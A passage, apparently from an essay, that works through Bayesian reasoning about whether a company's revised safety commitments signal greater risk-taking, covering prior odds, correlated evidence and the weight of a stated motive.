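| 80% | 92% | 97% |

Someone who trusts the company and someone who doesn't can therefore read the same revision, reason correctly and still disagree. Even the choice of a neutral starting point is debatable. If the reader gives each of the three explanations an equal chance, the starting odds of greater risk-taking are 1 to 2, and the same observation raises its probability to 60% instead of 75%.

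The last column of the table applies only if the observations are independent, and observations about a single revision rarely are. A company that publishes no reasons will often publish no new evidence either, so a reader who notices both learns little more than from noticing one. Suppose that, given the first observation, the second is only 1.2 times as likely if the company is taking greater risks as it is otherwise. The probability of greater risk-taking then rises from 75% to 78%, not 90%. Similarly, a single decision to write a more flexible document could have produced fifty weakened commitments in one revision, so they are not fifty separate pieces of evidence.

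Evidence can also favor an innocent explanation. If the company then published a trial that was three times as likely under such an explanation, the reader would return to 50%. A frank statement of motive can outweigh many ambiguous edits. Suppose a company says it loosened a rule because its rivals would not wait. If that statement is 20 times as likely when the company is accepting more risk than when it is not, a reader who began at 50% should move to about 95%.
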